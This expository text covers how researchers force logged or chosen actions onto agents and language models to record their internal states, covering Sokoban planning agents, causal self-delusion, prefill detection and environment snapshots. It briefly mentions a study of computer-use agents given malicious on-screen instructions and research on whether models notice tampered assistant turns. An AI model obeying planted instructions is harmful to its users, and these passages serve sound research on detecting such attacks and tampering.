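Clamping an agent to its own complete log in an unchanged world gives the same result as a fixed replay, so the environment doesn't need to run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* recovered hidden states by fixed replay. The researchers had the exact tokens of every run, so they cut each run after the agent's 1st, 3rd, 5th or 10th turn, fed the whole prefix back through the model, and read the activations at the last token from four of its 40 layers.

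A live environment becomes useful when the researcher changes it, for example by adding a wall or giving an opponent a new seed. Observations stored from the original run don't include the new wall or the opponent's new moves.

Forcing logged actions is also useful when the log contains only actions. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, has no randomness once a level has started. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each observation consists of 448 numbers. A 120-step episode therefore contains 53,760 observation values but only 120 actions, and anyone with the level and the actions can regenerate the observations. This requires the same version of the game and, in a game with randomness, the same seed. If a few of the original observations survive, they are worth comparing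 with the regenerated ones.

In the remaining case, the agent takes over partway through a run. Once it does something that isn't in the log, a fixed replay has no observation to return, but a live environment can keep producing observations.

Studies use "teacher forcing" and similar terms for different designs, so the name is a poor guide to which design a study used. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "teacher forcing" for a way of training small recurrent networks to predict people's choices. The network predicts each choice from the person's recorded earlier choices and feedback, and no environment runs. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "teacher-forced replay" in a study of computer-using agents. This is fixed replay, because no live environment runs. The study used it to remove differences in the agent's own past actions, so that hidden states would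 be comparable between clean runs and runs with malicious instructions planted on the screen. In robot navigation, *Robust Navigation with Language Pretraining and Stochastic Sampling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses "teacher-forcing" for clamping during training, when the agent follows an expert's route through a building and sees the view from each new position.

Of these, only the computer-use study reads an agent's hidden states. Cao and colleagues use their networks to judge how human-like language-model agents are when they act freely in psychological tasks, including gambling games and memory tests. The memory they give those agents suggests a way around the problem of leftover reasoning, because the basic record of each step contains only the observation, the executed action and the next observation.

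### When the log no longer fits the world

A log lists moves that made sense in the environment where they were recorded. In the T-maze, the original run has 20 moves forward and then a left turn. If the researcher lengthens the corridor by five squares, the agent turns left too early and walks into the side wall. If the researcher shortens it by five squares, the agent reaches the junction after 15 moves, pushes against the end wall five times, and then turns left. The shortened run still succeeds, so a researcher who checks only the final score would miss that the agent spent about a quarter of the run pushing against a wall.

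Errors can also build up. In Sokoban, a player who walks into a wall stays where they are, so one extra wall can leave the agent a square away from its logged position. Later moves may then push a box that the player walked past in the original run, and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. Similarly, Li and colleagues warn that written directions, such as "turn left at the sofa", may no longer apply once an agent strays far from its route.

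There are several signs to look for:

- *Moves that have no effect.* The researcher can compare the agent's position before and after every forced move and count the ones that did nothing.
- *The first difference from the original run.* If the original world states are available, the researcher can find the step at which the two runs diverge and check whether the planned change explains it.
- *Moves that the agent considers very unlikely.* Step 2 saves the probability $\pi(a^*_t \mid m_t)$ that the agent would have chosen the forced action. Its surprise value is $-\ln \pi(a^*_t \mid m_t)$, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

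The researcher may have intended a single high surprise value, as with the forced right turn after a left cue. A long run of high values suggests that the log no longer fits the agent. Low values don't prove that the log fits, because the agent may be likely to choose the next logged action even in a state it would never have reached on its own.

Cao and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies that replay a person's experience to a language model as text. The history may record that the model chose option A when it would almost certainly have chosen B, and the model must then continue from there. The replay also returns the model to the person's path at every step, so it never faces the consequences of its own mistakes. Clamping an agent to a person's choices would have the same effect. A model could behave much like a person in such a test, yet diverge from human behavior within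 a few steps of acting for itself.

The simplest safeguard is to clamp for as short a time as possible and discard everything after the first unplanned difference. If the researcher needs a long route, it may be better to store the places the agent visited than the moves it made. A script can then work out how to reach each place in the changed world, for example by walking the agent round a new wall. But this changes the number of steps between places, so the researcher has to match recordings by position instead of by time.

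### Whose actions to force

| Source of actions | What it is good for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | Keeping the route the same while the world changes | It keeps the agent's habits too, such as drifting towards the cued side |
| Another agent's or a person's log | Giving several agents the same route | The route may lead to situations the agent never learned to handle |
| A script or random moves | Visiting states evenly, or separating the route from the cue | The behaviour may have no purpose, unlike anything the agent does |
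| "Do nothing" | Giving the network more processing time with the same view | The world may move on anyway, or waiting may be rare in training |

Replaying another agent's log can put an agent in unfamiliar states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) had agents take over in the middle of successful runs by other, independently trained agents. The states that six agents visited hardly overlapped, even when the same algorithm had trained them. One ordinary agent did badly from many of the others' states, although success was still possible there. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which uses an agent's older runs, did well from most of them. So when a probe fails on another agent's log, the unfamiliar states may be the cause.

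*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies tests in unfamiliar states by where the state comes from. The agent can act normally and then take $k$ random actions, start from a state that a human player reached, or start midway through another agent's run. If the agent has memory, how it reaches the state matters. If a researcher clamps it to the other agent's actions from the beginning, it observes the whole route and its memory updates along the way. If the researcher places it directly at the midpoint, its memory contains nothing from the route.

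Random moves avoid favouring any agent's habits, but in a large world they may never get far from the start. Schlegel and colleagues note that test data for recurrent agents has to consist of coherent sequences that the agent could actually experience, and that random behaviour can leave much of a larger environment unseen. A live environment keeps the sequences coherent, because each observation follows from the last action, but it doesn't ensure that they reach the interesting parts of the environment.

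Allchin's tests with random play are a favourable case. The hidden machines have few states, and the agents' own runs already covered at least 93% of them on average, so random play mostly changed how often each state occurred. The environment also picked about half of the symbols at random during normal episodes, so the agents had plenty of experience with moves they had not chosen. Clamping and fixed replay are equivalent in these tests because the agent observes nothing about the machine except the symbols, so a list of random symbols contains everything a replay needs.

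An agent's training also affects which actions are unusual for it. An agent trained only by teacher-forcing has never seen the results of its own choices, so it is used to clamped runs along expert routes and unfamiliar with free runs. Li and colleagues trained navigation agents with expert actions only, with the agent's own actions only, or with a coin flip choosing between the two at each step. In buildings new to the agents, their best language model reached the goal 51% of the time with either pure method and 59% with the mixture. The mixture presumably helped because the agents had practised recovering from mistakes without getting lost too often.

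### Forcing an agent to wait

The best-studied forced action is doing nothing. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network not designed to plan could use extra computation time. They trained agents on Sokoban levels with four boxes, where one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks, called DRCs, stack several LSTM layers whose memory is laid out like the game board, and most versions run the stack several times per move.

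Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to take up to ten "do nothing" actions at the start of each Sokoban level before giving them control. The DRC networks' success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, averaged over five networks that each played the same 5,000 levels. A simpler LSTM without the board layout did not improve. Guez and colleagues conclude that the DRCs had learned a strategy that they refine over repeated steps. The LSTM comparison is weaker evidence that the layout matters, because LSTMs of this kind already played Sokoban poorly.

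Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define these "thinking steps" as steps at which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action is not executed. This is a special case of action clamping in which the forced action leaves the world unchanged, so $w_{t+1} = w_t$ and $o_{t+1} = o_t$, while the memory keeps updating. Their main agent had only four moves and no "do nothing" action, so repeating the observation was the only way to make it wait.

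If nothing else in the game moves, replaying the same frame while the agent waits would give the same activations as running the live game. The researcher needs the live game once the agent gets control back, which is also when the researcher finds out whether waiting helped. If other things move, the two methods differ from the start. In Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while the agent does nothing, but they stand still if the researcher repeats the last frame.

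In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them, so the extra time seems to help by preventing hasty moves.

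They also recorded what happened inside the network during the wait. For each square of the board, their main probe predicts which way the agent will push a box from there, and together these predictions form a plan. During the thinking steps, the plan grew longer and its F1 score rose. (F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of real pushes that the probe finds.) The agent's view stayed the same during these steps, so new information from the board can't explain the improvement.

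Bush and colleagues found the same pattern in a separately trained DRC. They held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of processing. Their probes for the agent's future moves and box pushes improved over those rounds. They also gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it solved more levels of both difficulties when it had time to think.

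These probes are scored against what the agent later does, so a rising score means that the network is settling on its future behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good. The success rates show that the plans also get better. Part of the low early scores could come from the probes themselves, because both were applied to kinds of activations missing from their training data. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming, and Bush and colleagues trained their probe only on the last round of processing in each step.

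Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved every million steps during early training. The copies whose activations gave the best probe scores also gained the most from five thinking steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plan when it waits, but many things improve together during training, and a correlation can't separate them.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. They suspected that it was circling to get more time to plan. The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes, and it then rose faster than usual (0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60). Forcing six thinking steps at the start of the level removed about three quarters of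 the early circles.

They then replaced the circles one by one. Whenever the agent was about to start a circle of $N$ steps, they made it wait $N$ steps instead and then gave it back control. In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps afterwards, the length of the median solution in the training levels. In those levels, the agent needed the extra processing time but not the changing views from circling.

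## How a forced action alters the agent's internal state

Forcing an agent to wait in Sokoban gives it little to misinterpret, because the board doesn't change. Forcing a turn in a maze or a command on a computer interferes more. The forced action enters the agent's memory through the previous-action input or the next observation, and the network may process it as if it had been chosen for a good reason.

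### Seeing an action and setting one

A passenger who watches a local driver turn left learns something about where the station is. If the passenger grabs the wheel and turns left instead, the turn itself gives no information about the station, and the passenger can learn only from what comes into view afterwards. In the theory of causality, the passenger's turn is an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$ for an action $a$, while watching the driver is observation.

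Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what happens when a model confuses the two. In their prize-or-frog game, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. A model learns the game from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that somebody opens. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly work out that

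$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0} = 1$$

Now the model has to pick a box without any information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that. The correct answer is $P(\theta=1 \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = \tfrac12$, since a random pick doesn't depend on where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake self-delusion.

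The difference comes down to one term. After the outcome $o$, the two calculations are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$
$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The term $P(a \mid \theta)$ describes how an informed expert chooses, so it belongs in the calculation only if someone with that information chose the action.

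Opening the box settles the question in prize-or-frog, but with noisier feedback the delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its estimate that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model treats its own pull as an expert's, the estimate instead rises to 33%, because the pull multiplies the odds by six and the loss only divides them by three. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, and after five losses in a row the estimate reaches 89%.

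In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, models that made the mistake of not treating their past actions as interventions settled on a wrong machine, and one of them pulled the same wrong machine 19 times. In the three runs where models treated past actions as interventions, they all ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

### How false information gets into a recording

If a network has learned that actions come from a well-informed agent, an action forced by a researcher changes its memory as though the action were evidence about the environment, even when the researcher had no such information. The same error occurs when the network samples an action itself and then updates its memory as if an informed agent had chosen it.

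Suppose an agent learned the wide corridor by imitating an expert who takes 90% of its sideways steps towards the cued side. Halfway along, the agent's memory assigns 80% probability to a left cue, and the researcher forces one step to the right. If the agent treats the step as the expert's, it multiplies its four-to-one odds for the left cue by one ninth, which lowers the probability to 31%. A probe for the cue would now decode "right". The forced step supplied evidence for the wrong cue, but the researcher might conclude that forced movement erases the memory. Removing the previous-action input may not help, because the agent can infer the step from seeing the right wall come closer.

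Agents trained by reinforcement learning on their own behaviour are less likely to mistake a forced action for evidence about the world. Their past actions depended only on their own memory and on chance, so an agent that remembers everything learns nothing about the world from having acted. In practice, though, memory loses information, and an agent may rely on the effects of its actions to recover it. For example, an agent might drift left after a left cue, forget the cue, and later infer it from being near the left wall, much as the memoryless maze agent of Déletang and colleagues did. Forcing that agent to the right wall replaces its only record of the cue with a wrong one.

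Forced actions can also give the agent true information that it should not have. For example, when a replay starts after the cue, drift in the logged moves can reveal the cue to an agent that never saw it. Ortega and colleagues make the matching distinction for language models, treating words from a user who knows something as observations and the model's own words as interventions.

All of this requires a hidden common cause, which is a variable that influenced the actions in the training data, affects what happens next, and is unknown to the agent. In the corridor, this variable is the cue. If the agent remembers the cue with certainty, a forced action can't change its belief about the cue. More generally, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states that once the agent observes the hidden variable $\theta$, conditioning and intervening lead to the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues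 point out that the danger is also small when observations reveal a lot about $\theta$. The risk is fairly low in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, and higher in a maze where the agent has half forgotten the cue.

Training can also protect an agent, as in the method Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The agent acts first, and the expert then reveals what it would have done. Training rewards the agent for having given the expert's action a high probability, but the agent's memory receives the action it actually took. Because the agent's own actions don't reflect the expert's private knowledge, the network learns not to treat them as evidence of it. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this training because they don't show what would have followed if the expert had taken the agent's action instead. Borrowing a continuation from another recording doesn't work either,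 since its hidden variable may differ. Agents trained only on demonstrations therefore need the most care. Language models start out this way, because they are first trained to predict text by people who had information the model lacks.

### Language models reading their own text and other text

In a chat, a language model's text appears in a turn marked as the assistant's. A prefill is text that someone else writes into that turn, and the model continues it as if the text were its own. A prefill is a forced action, and researchers can use it to compare actions the model chose with actions it didn't choose while reading every activation.

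*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that, across several model families, the entropy of a chat-trained model's next-token prediction is three to four times lower when the model processes its own output than when it processes other text. Entropy here is $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when the model is certain and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely.

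The assistant's turn lowers entropy whatever it contains, so some of that gap doesn't depend on who wrote the text. In a better-controlled test, five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters and almost zero for those with two billion. A model that had only been pretrained showed no such difference.

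Activations also changed. G. and Lindsey grouped the hidden states at one layer by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group. The averages form a curve through activation space that shows where the network represents surprise, and G. and Lindsey drew similar curves for entropy. In one chat model and one conversation format, they compared the curves for the model's own replies with the curves for replies swapped in from a smaller model. The two sets of curves lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so the network used almost unrelated directions for the same quantity. This result covers only surprise and entropy, and a probe for something else, such as which file an agent is editing, might work equally well on both kinds of text.

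Surprise also affects what the model does next. Let $S$ be the surprise of a token, $-\ln p$, and $\Delta H$ the change in entropy after the model reads it. G. and Lindsey fitted

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx \alpha\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

with a similar positive slope $\alpha$ in chats and in web text. A token that is more surprising than expected therefore leaves the model less certain about what follows. In chats $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token with the expected amount of surprise. When the researchers pushed the activations along the surprise curve, entropy moved with them, whereas pushing along the entropy curve did almost nothing. A forced action can thus make an agent's later choices more random even if its content is harmless.

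G. and Lindsey ran some of their experiments on only one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all the models they used were well behind the best available. They used simple prompts and no agent runs. An agent's context mixes its own text with file contents and tool results every few lines, and these experiments don't show how the effect behaves there.

### A stored plan to compare against

G. and Lindsey asked their model to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 attempts the answers clustered on a few foods, so the topic was largely determined before the model wrote anything. They then forced the opening "Haggis is", which the same model had written in reply to a request to describe haggis. Entropy in the rest of the answer was higher than when those words followed the haggis request, for all eight topics they tried. An unfamiliar writing style can't explain the difference,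 because the model had written the opening itself, but the opening conflicted with what it had been about to write.

In another experiment, the model answered a question and then judged whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. The researchers left the text unchanged but altered the key-value cache, the model's memory state, by replacing the entries for the user's question with entries computed from a different question. After the model freely answered "think of a food", for example, the cache might hold entries from a question about haggis. In all eight topics, at least one timing of the change made the model wrongly report a prefill. Changing the cache to match a real prefill had the opposite effect. In five topics where the model had detected the prefill with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99, the probability fell below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth.

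The change worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its memory of the question only when it needs to. This comparison does not depend on the surprise and entropy directions, because the part of the change along them had no effect on the verdict. The result is a concern for anyone recording from an agent, because an agent whose memory does not match its history can treat an action it chose freely as forced.

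Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison in Claude Opus 4.1. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence. The model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the forced word, did not have this effect.

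The effect appeared only for some layers and strengths, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and that the set-up is artificial. Still, it suggests that the agent's memory when it acts can include a trace of the intended action, which a forced action then contradicts. This is another reason to save the agent's preferred action at each clamped step.

### How often models notice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models detect prefills when asked. They used harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted prefills that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of prefills in its reasoning, 35% at the start of its answer, and 9% in an earlier turn, and it never flagged unaltered text. Most other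 models also had false-positive rates near zero, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 8% on reasoning.

These rates depend heavily on the question. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on reasoning prefills reached 96%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on tampered and untampered text, so chance is 50%. In a separate test with no question about tampering, 14 models continued conversations in which another source had replaced one assistant turn, and every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. An agent's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that it processed the forced text normally.

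A model can also drift back to its own preference without reporting anything. Wang and colleagues call this resistance, and it barely correlated with detection across models and conditions (0.08). The two depend on different features of the text. Having another model reword the prefill raised the odds that Opus detected it nearly fivefold but had little effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance 32-fold and those of detection less than twofold.

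Results on agent transcripts were much less consistent. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had supposedly done something seriously harmful, but its false-positive rate is unknown because there were no transcripts of its own misconduct. On ordinary transcripts, its balanced accuracy for software repairs was 80% with one wording of the question and 54% with another, and it was near chance on everyday chats. GPT-5.2 did well on the chats and poorly on the repairs. Some models were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had worked.

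Wang and colleagues saved their transcripts and reloaded them with Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute. In some cases, Inspect added a tag with an encoded message number to the end of GPT-5.2's turns. The transcript viewer did not show the tags, but they were in the text sent to the model, and Opus 4.5 cited them as proof that the messages were not its own. On chats, Opus 4.5's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. A researcher who reloads a run could easily mistake an effect of such tags for an effect of forcing.

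### Surprise, style or authorship

A sceptic could say that none of this is about authorship, and that the models are reacting to improbable or oddly written text. In one sense this has to be right. If a researcher forces exactly the tokens that the model would have produced, the activations match those of the free run, just as they do when a frozen network replays its own complete log. No input marks who wrote a token. Authorship can matter only through some difference between the forced text and what the model would have written in that place. (Lindsey's experiment is no exception, because it altered the activations directly.)

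Even if the sceptic is right, the recording still doesn't represent a free run, because its activations differ. But the cause of the difference matters, because different causes need different remedies.

There is strong evidence that models rely on style when they judge whether text outside their own turn is theirs. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five models whether a piece of code was their own, and balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 did better when picking its own code from a pair, with 82% correct against Grok 4 Fast, but choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was longer. Once the researchers removed comments, type labels and distinctive variable names, ten of twelve results fell to chance. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*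 (2025), replacing two words with synonyms made models worse at recognising their own answers. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models to name the exact source of a text, and they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Surprise explains some of the remaining results but not all. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write summaries in the voices of 22 characters and then asked the model, in its normal voice, whether it had written them. The more uncertain the model was when reading a character's text, relative to when it played that character, the less often it claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81). But it almost never claimed famous passages it had memorized, even though it read them with very low entropy, so low surprise isn't enough for a model to treat a text as its own.

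Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to separate its news summaries from those of human journalists. Even without the original prompt, the classifier ranked a model summary above a human one about 99% of the time. Ranking summaries by how improbable they were under the model was at or near chance for three models and mostly backwards for a fourth. Because the comparison was with human writing, the classifier may have detected machine-written style in general. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) compared a model's text with that of others and found that hidden states separated them even when the model's answer about a single text did not. A model's report about a forced action is therefore a poor guide to how the action changed its activations.

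### Checking a recording for these effects

The cheapest check uses the logged probability that the agent gave each forced action, which the clamping procedure already saves. The surprise value is hard to interpret alone, because an undecided agent finds all its options fairly surprising. If an agent samples its actions from its policy, their average surprise equals the policy's entropy, $\sum_a \pi(a)\,(-\ln \pi(a)) = H$. It is therefore better to subtract the entropy and look at the excess:

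$$e_t = -\ln \pi(a^*_t \mid m_t) - H_t$$

| Agent's probabilities | Forced action | Surprise | Entropy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each of four moves | Any of them | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 97% for one move, 1% for each of three others | The 97% move | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| 97% for one move, 1% for each of three others | A 1% move | 4.61 | 0.17 | 4.44 |
| 50% for each of two boxes | Either box | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

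Over a long run of the agent's own sampled actions, the excess averages about zero. For an agent that always takes its most probable action, the average is negative, so the right baseline is a set of free runs with the same sampling settings.

A text command consists of many tokens, and averaging surprise over all of them can hide high surprise on the first few. G. found that when the model reads text in a character's voice, its surprise starts high and falls as it adapts to the voice, so the first few tokens of a forced command are the ones to inspect.

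The prize-or-frog game in the last row of the table shows what this check misses. Neither box is a surprising choice under the model, yet forcing one can make the model certain about the prize. To catch this kind of error, the researcher needs a probe for the hidden variable. In the wide corridor, the researcher could flip a coin to choose whether to force a step left or right, so that the step is independent of the cue. If the probe's reading then shifts towards the forced side, the agent is treating the step as evidence.

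The agent's own logs are the safest source of forced actions, and the text that reaches the model should match the original run token for token, including parts that the viewer hides. If the experiment needs an action the agent rarely takes, the researcher can rerun the agent until it takes that action by itself, then log the result. An action with a probability of 2% takes 50 attempts on average. The model's own reasoning then leads up to the action, although these runs may be unusual in other ways. An easier substitute is to imitate the agent's writing. When Wang and colleagues used five examples of Opus's normal answers as a guide for writing prefills, detection fell from 34% to 6% for prefilled reasoning and from 35% to zero for prefilled answer openings. Resistance fell by less, so a prefill that the model doesn't notice may still conflict with what it was going to do.

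Finally, the researcher can force likely and unlikely actions from the same situation and compare the activations afterwards. Different actions usually lead to different observations, so it helps to find actions with the same result, such as two commands that print the same file, one that the agent would normally use and one that it almost never uses. If an encoding persists after the usual command but fades after the rare one, the unexpected action is the likely cause. If it fades equally after both, the cause is probably something else, perhaps an incomplete log or the wrong starting memory.

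## Saving and restoring the environment

Comparing a usual command with a rare one requires starting both from the same situation. An agent may need many attempts to reach that situation again, so saving the world state once and returning to it is easier. The agent's memory has to match the restored world, but it usually sits in a different program and has to be saved separately.

A snapshot of the environment is complete if the restored copy responds to any later actions exactly as the original would have. Let $o_{t+k}$ be the observation that the original environment would return $k$ steps after the snapshot, and $\tilde o_{t+k}$ the one that the restored copy returns. A complete snapshot satisfies

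$$\tilde o_{t+k} = o_{t+k} \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all action sequences } a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots$$

Rewards and end-of-episode signals count as observations here. The snapshot can omit a log file that nothing reads, but it can't omit something just because the agent can't see it yet. In the T-maze at step 10, the snapshot must include which side earns the reward. If the program picks the side again at random after each restore, an agent with perfect memory turns the wrong way half the time.

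### What snapshots leave out

Programmers rarely forget to save the positions of objects. They are more likely to miss these:

- *Random-number generators.* The seed is not enough, because the program has already used up some of the numbers that follow from it. The snapshot needs each generator's current state, and there may be several generators. The Atari wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env* seeds two, one for the game and one for randomly varying how many frames an action lasts. (The foundation maintains many standard reinforcement-learning environments.)
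- *The last action.* According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the Atari environment by default has a 25% chance on each frame of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. What happens next therefore depends on the last executed action.
- *Solver internals.* Physics engines often start each calculation from the previous step's answer.
- *Timers and counters.* If an episode may last 100 steps and the researcher returns from step 90 to step 10 without resetting the counter, the restored episode ends ten steps later.
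- *Wrapper state.* A wrapper is code that sits between the simulator and the agent. EnvPool's *Atari* documentation lists seven, including one that ends the episode when the player loses a life and so has to remember how many lives were left. A frame stack may also sit in a wrapper. If the researcher restores only the game, the agent's next input combines one frame from the restored game with three from the abandoned one.
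- *Background processes.* On a real computer, a server or a test may still be running while the researcher copies the files.

Some values can also be out of date after a restore. In *how to restore previous state to gym environment*, a user found that an Atari game's image and memory read-out didn't change after a restore until the next action. A script that recorded the agent before that action would have shown it the last frame of the abandoned run. The simplest protection is to store the observation with the snapshot and give the agent that copy.

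An identity check finds most omissions from a saved state. The researcher saves the state, lets the environment run on, restores the state, repeats the original actions and compares the observations. *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a tutorial for the physics engine MuJoCo, shows a weaker version. It saves the state, takes five random steps, restores the state, reads it back and compares it with the saved copy. An incomplete snapshot would pass, because the test compares only the numbers in the snapshot. The random steps are still useful, because if the researcher restored straight after saving, a forgotten variable would still have its old value and the check would pass despite the omission.

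### Loading a copy or repeating the actions

A researcher can return to a state by loading a snapshot, or by restarting the environment with the original seed and repeating the logged actions. Repeating the actions needs no save function and very little storage. It also rebuilds the timers, frame stacks and solver internals, because the program goes through the same steps again. But the time it takes grows with the length of the run, and returning once to every step of a 200-step run takes about 20,000 steps.

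As with the Sokoban logs, re-execution works only with the same seed and the same software version. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) describe several changes that could break re-execution in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard Atari emulator for research. Version 0.7.4 changed the default number of frames per action from five to four and gave agents a smaller set of actions, so the same action number could mean a different joystick move. Version 0.12.0 fixed a bug in continuous control that had sent the wrong action when an agent moved down and left. An old log replayed in the new version would run without an error but take the agent somewhere else.

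Loading a snapshot is fast however long the run was, but it fails if the snapshot is incomplete. According to the MuJoCo tutorial, a snapshot may also fit only the model that produced it. This can be a problem for a researcher who wants to return to step 10 and add a wall, because the extra object changes the model.

Re-execution is harder for language-model agents, because computer commands rarely print exactly the same text twice. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways for a coding agent's new attempt to reuse states saved in earlier ones. Matching the full text of the history found a reusable state for only 2 of 248 runs, while comparing the files found one for 91. They attribute the failed text matches to trivial differences such as timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary folders. Separate attempts also choose different commands, so these differences can't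 be the whole explanation.

A different timestamp in a command's output changes the language model's observation, and therefore its activations. A researcher can avoid this by re-executing the commands to rebuild the files while giving the agent the original outputs from the log. Liu and colleagues needed 79 milliseconds per check to compare the files, which was too slow for training with hundreds of machines but is fast enough for a researcher to confirm that the rebuilt files are the same.

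The best-known use of saved states is Go-Explore, a method that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021 for hard exploration games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ordinary agents in these games rarely got back to the distant rooms they had found by chance. Go-Explore kept an archive of promising states, loaded one, explored from there and added anything new to the archive. The version that loaded saved states explored with random actions, so there was no agent memory to restore. A researcher who records a recurrent network or a language model has to restore the agent's memory as well as the environment.

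### Atari games

The ALE supports exact restoration. Its state-copying function has an option to include the random-number generator, and the Farama Foundation says the emulator has been fully deterministic since version 0.7.0, which fixed the generator's initialization.

The option is easy to miss because some interfaces leave it off by default. The documentation page *Atari Environments* warns that restoring the default copy of the state will not give an identical environment, and names a separate function for copying the full state. The planning library plangym has a similar switch, and turning it off makes the environment stochastic. This randomness can be useful for sampling several possible futures from one position, but it looks like a fault in an identity check.

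The repeated actions also affect clamping, because an action that the researcher forces may start late or never take effect. If each action lasts four frames, the forced action has a 0.4% chance ($0.25^4$) of never taking effect and about a 25% chance of starting at least one frame late. The researcher can set the repeat probability to zero, but an agent trained with delays then plays a slightly different game.

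### Physics engines

MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation describes the engine as deterministic and defines three versions of its state, each containing the one before:

1. The *physics state* has positions, velocities, the activation of actuators such as artificial muscles, and a buffer of past signals for parts with delays.
2. The *full physics state* adds the time and the state of any plug-ins.
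3. The *integration state* adds the user's inputs, such as motor commands and applied forces, and the solver's warm start.

Two copies with the same integration state produce identical results. That state includes the warm start, which is the accelerations from the previous step. The solver uses them to make its first guess at the forces between touching objects, then improves that guess. Without the saved warm start, the solver begins from a different guess and reaches almost the same answer, but in many physical systems tiny differences grow exponentially. A difference of $10^{-16}$ that doubles every ten steps reaches 0.01 after about 465 steps. A short identity check would miss this, so the check should run for as long as the planned recording.

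Some interfaces save less. *MuJoCo API*, the documentation of an interface for the Julia language, describes a function that extracts only joint positions, joint velocities and actuator states. Restoring these values returns a robot to roughly the same pose and motion, but it isn't enough to repeat a run exactly. Even the integration state leaves out anything stored outside MuJoCo. If the task's code moves a target at random, the researcher also has to save the state of that code's random number generator.

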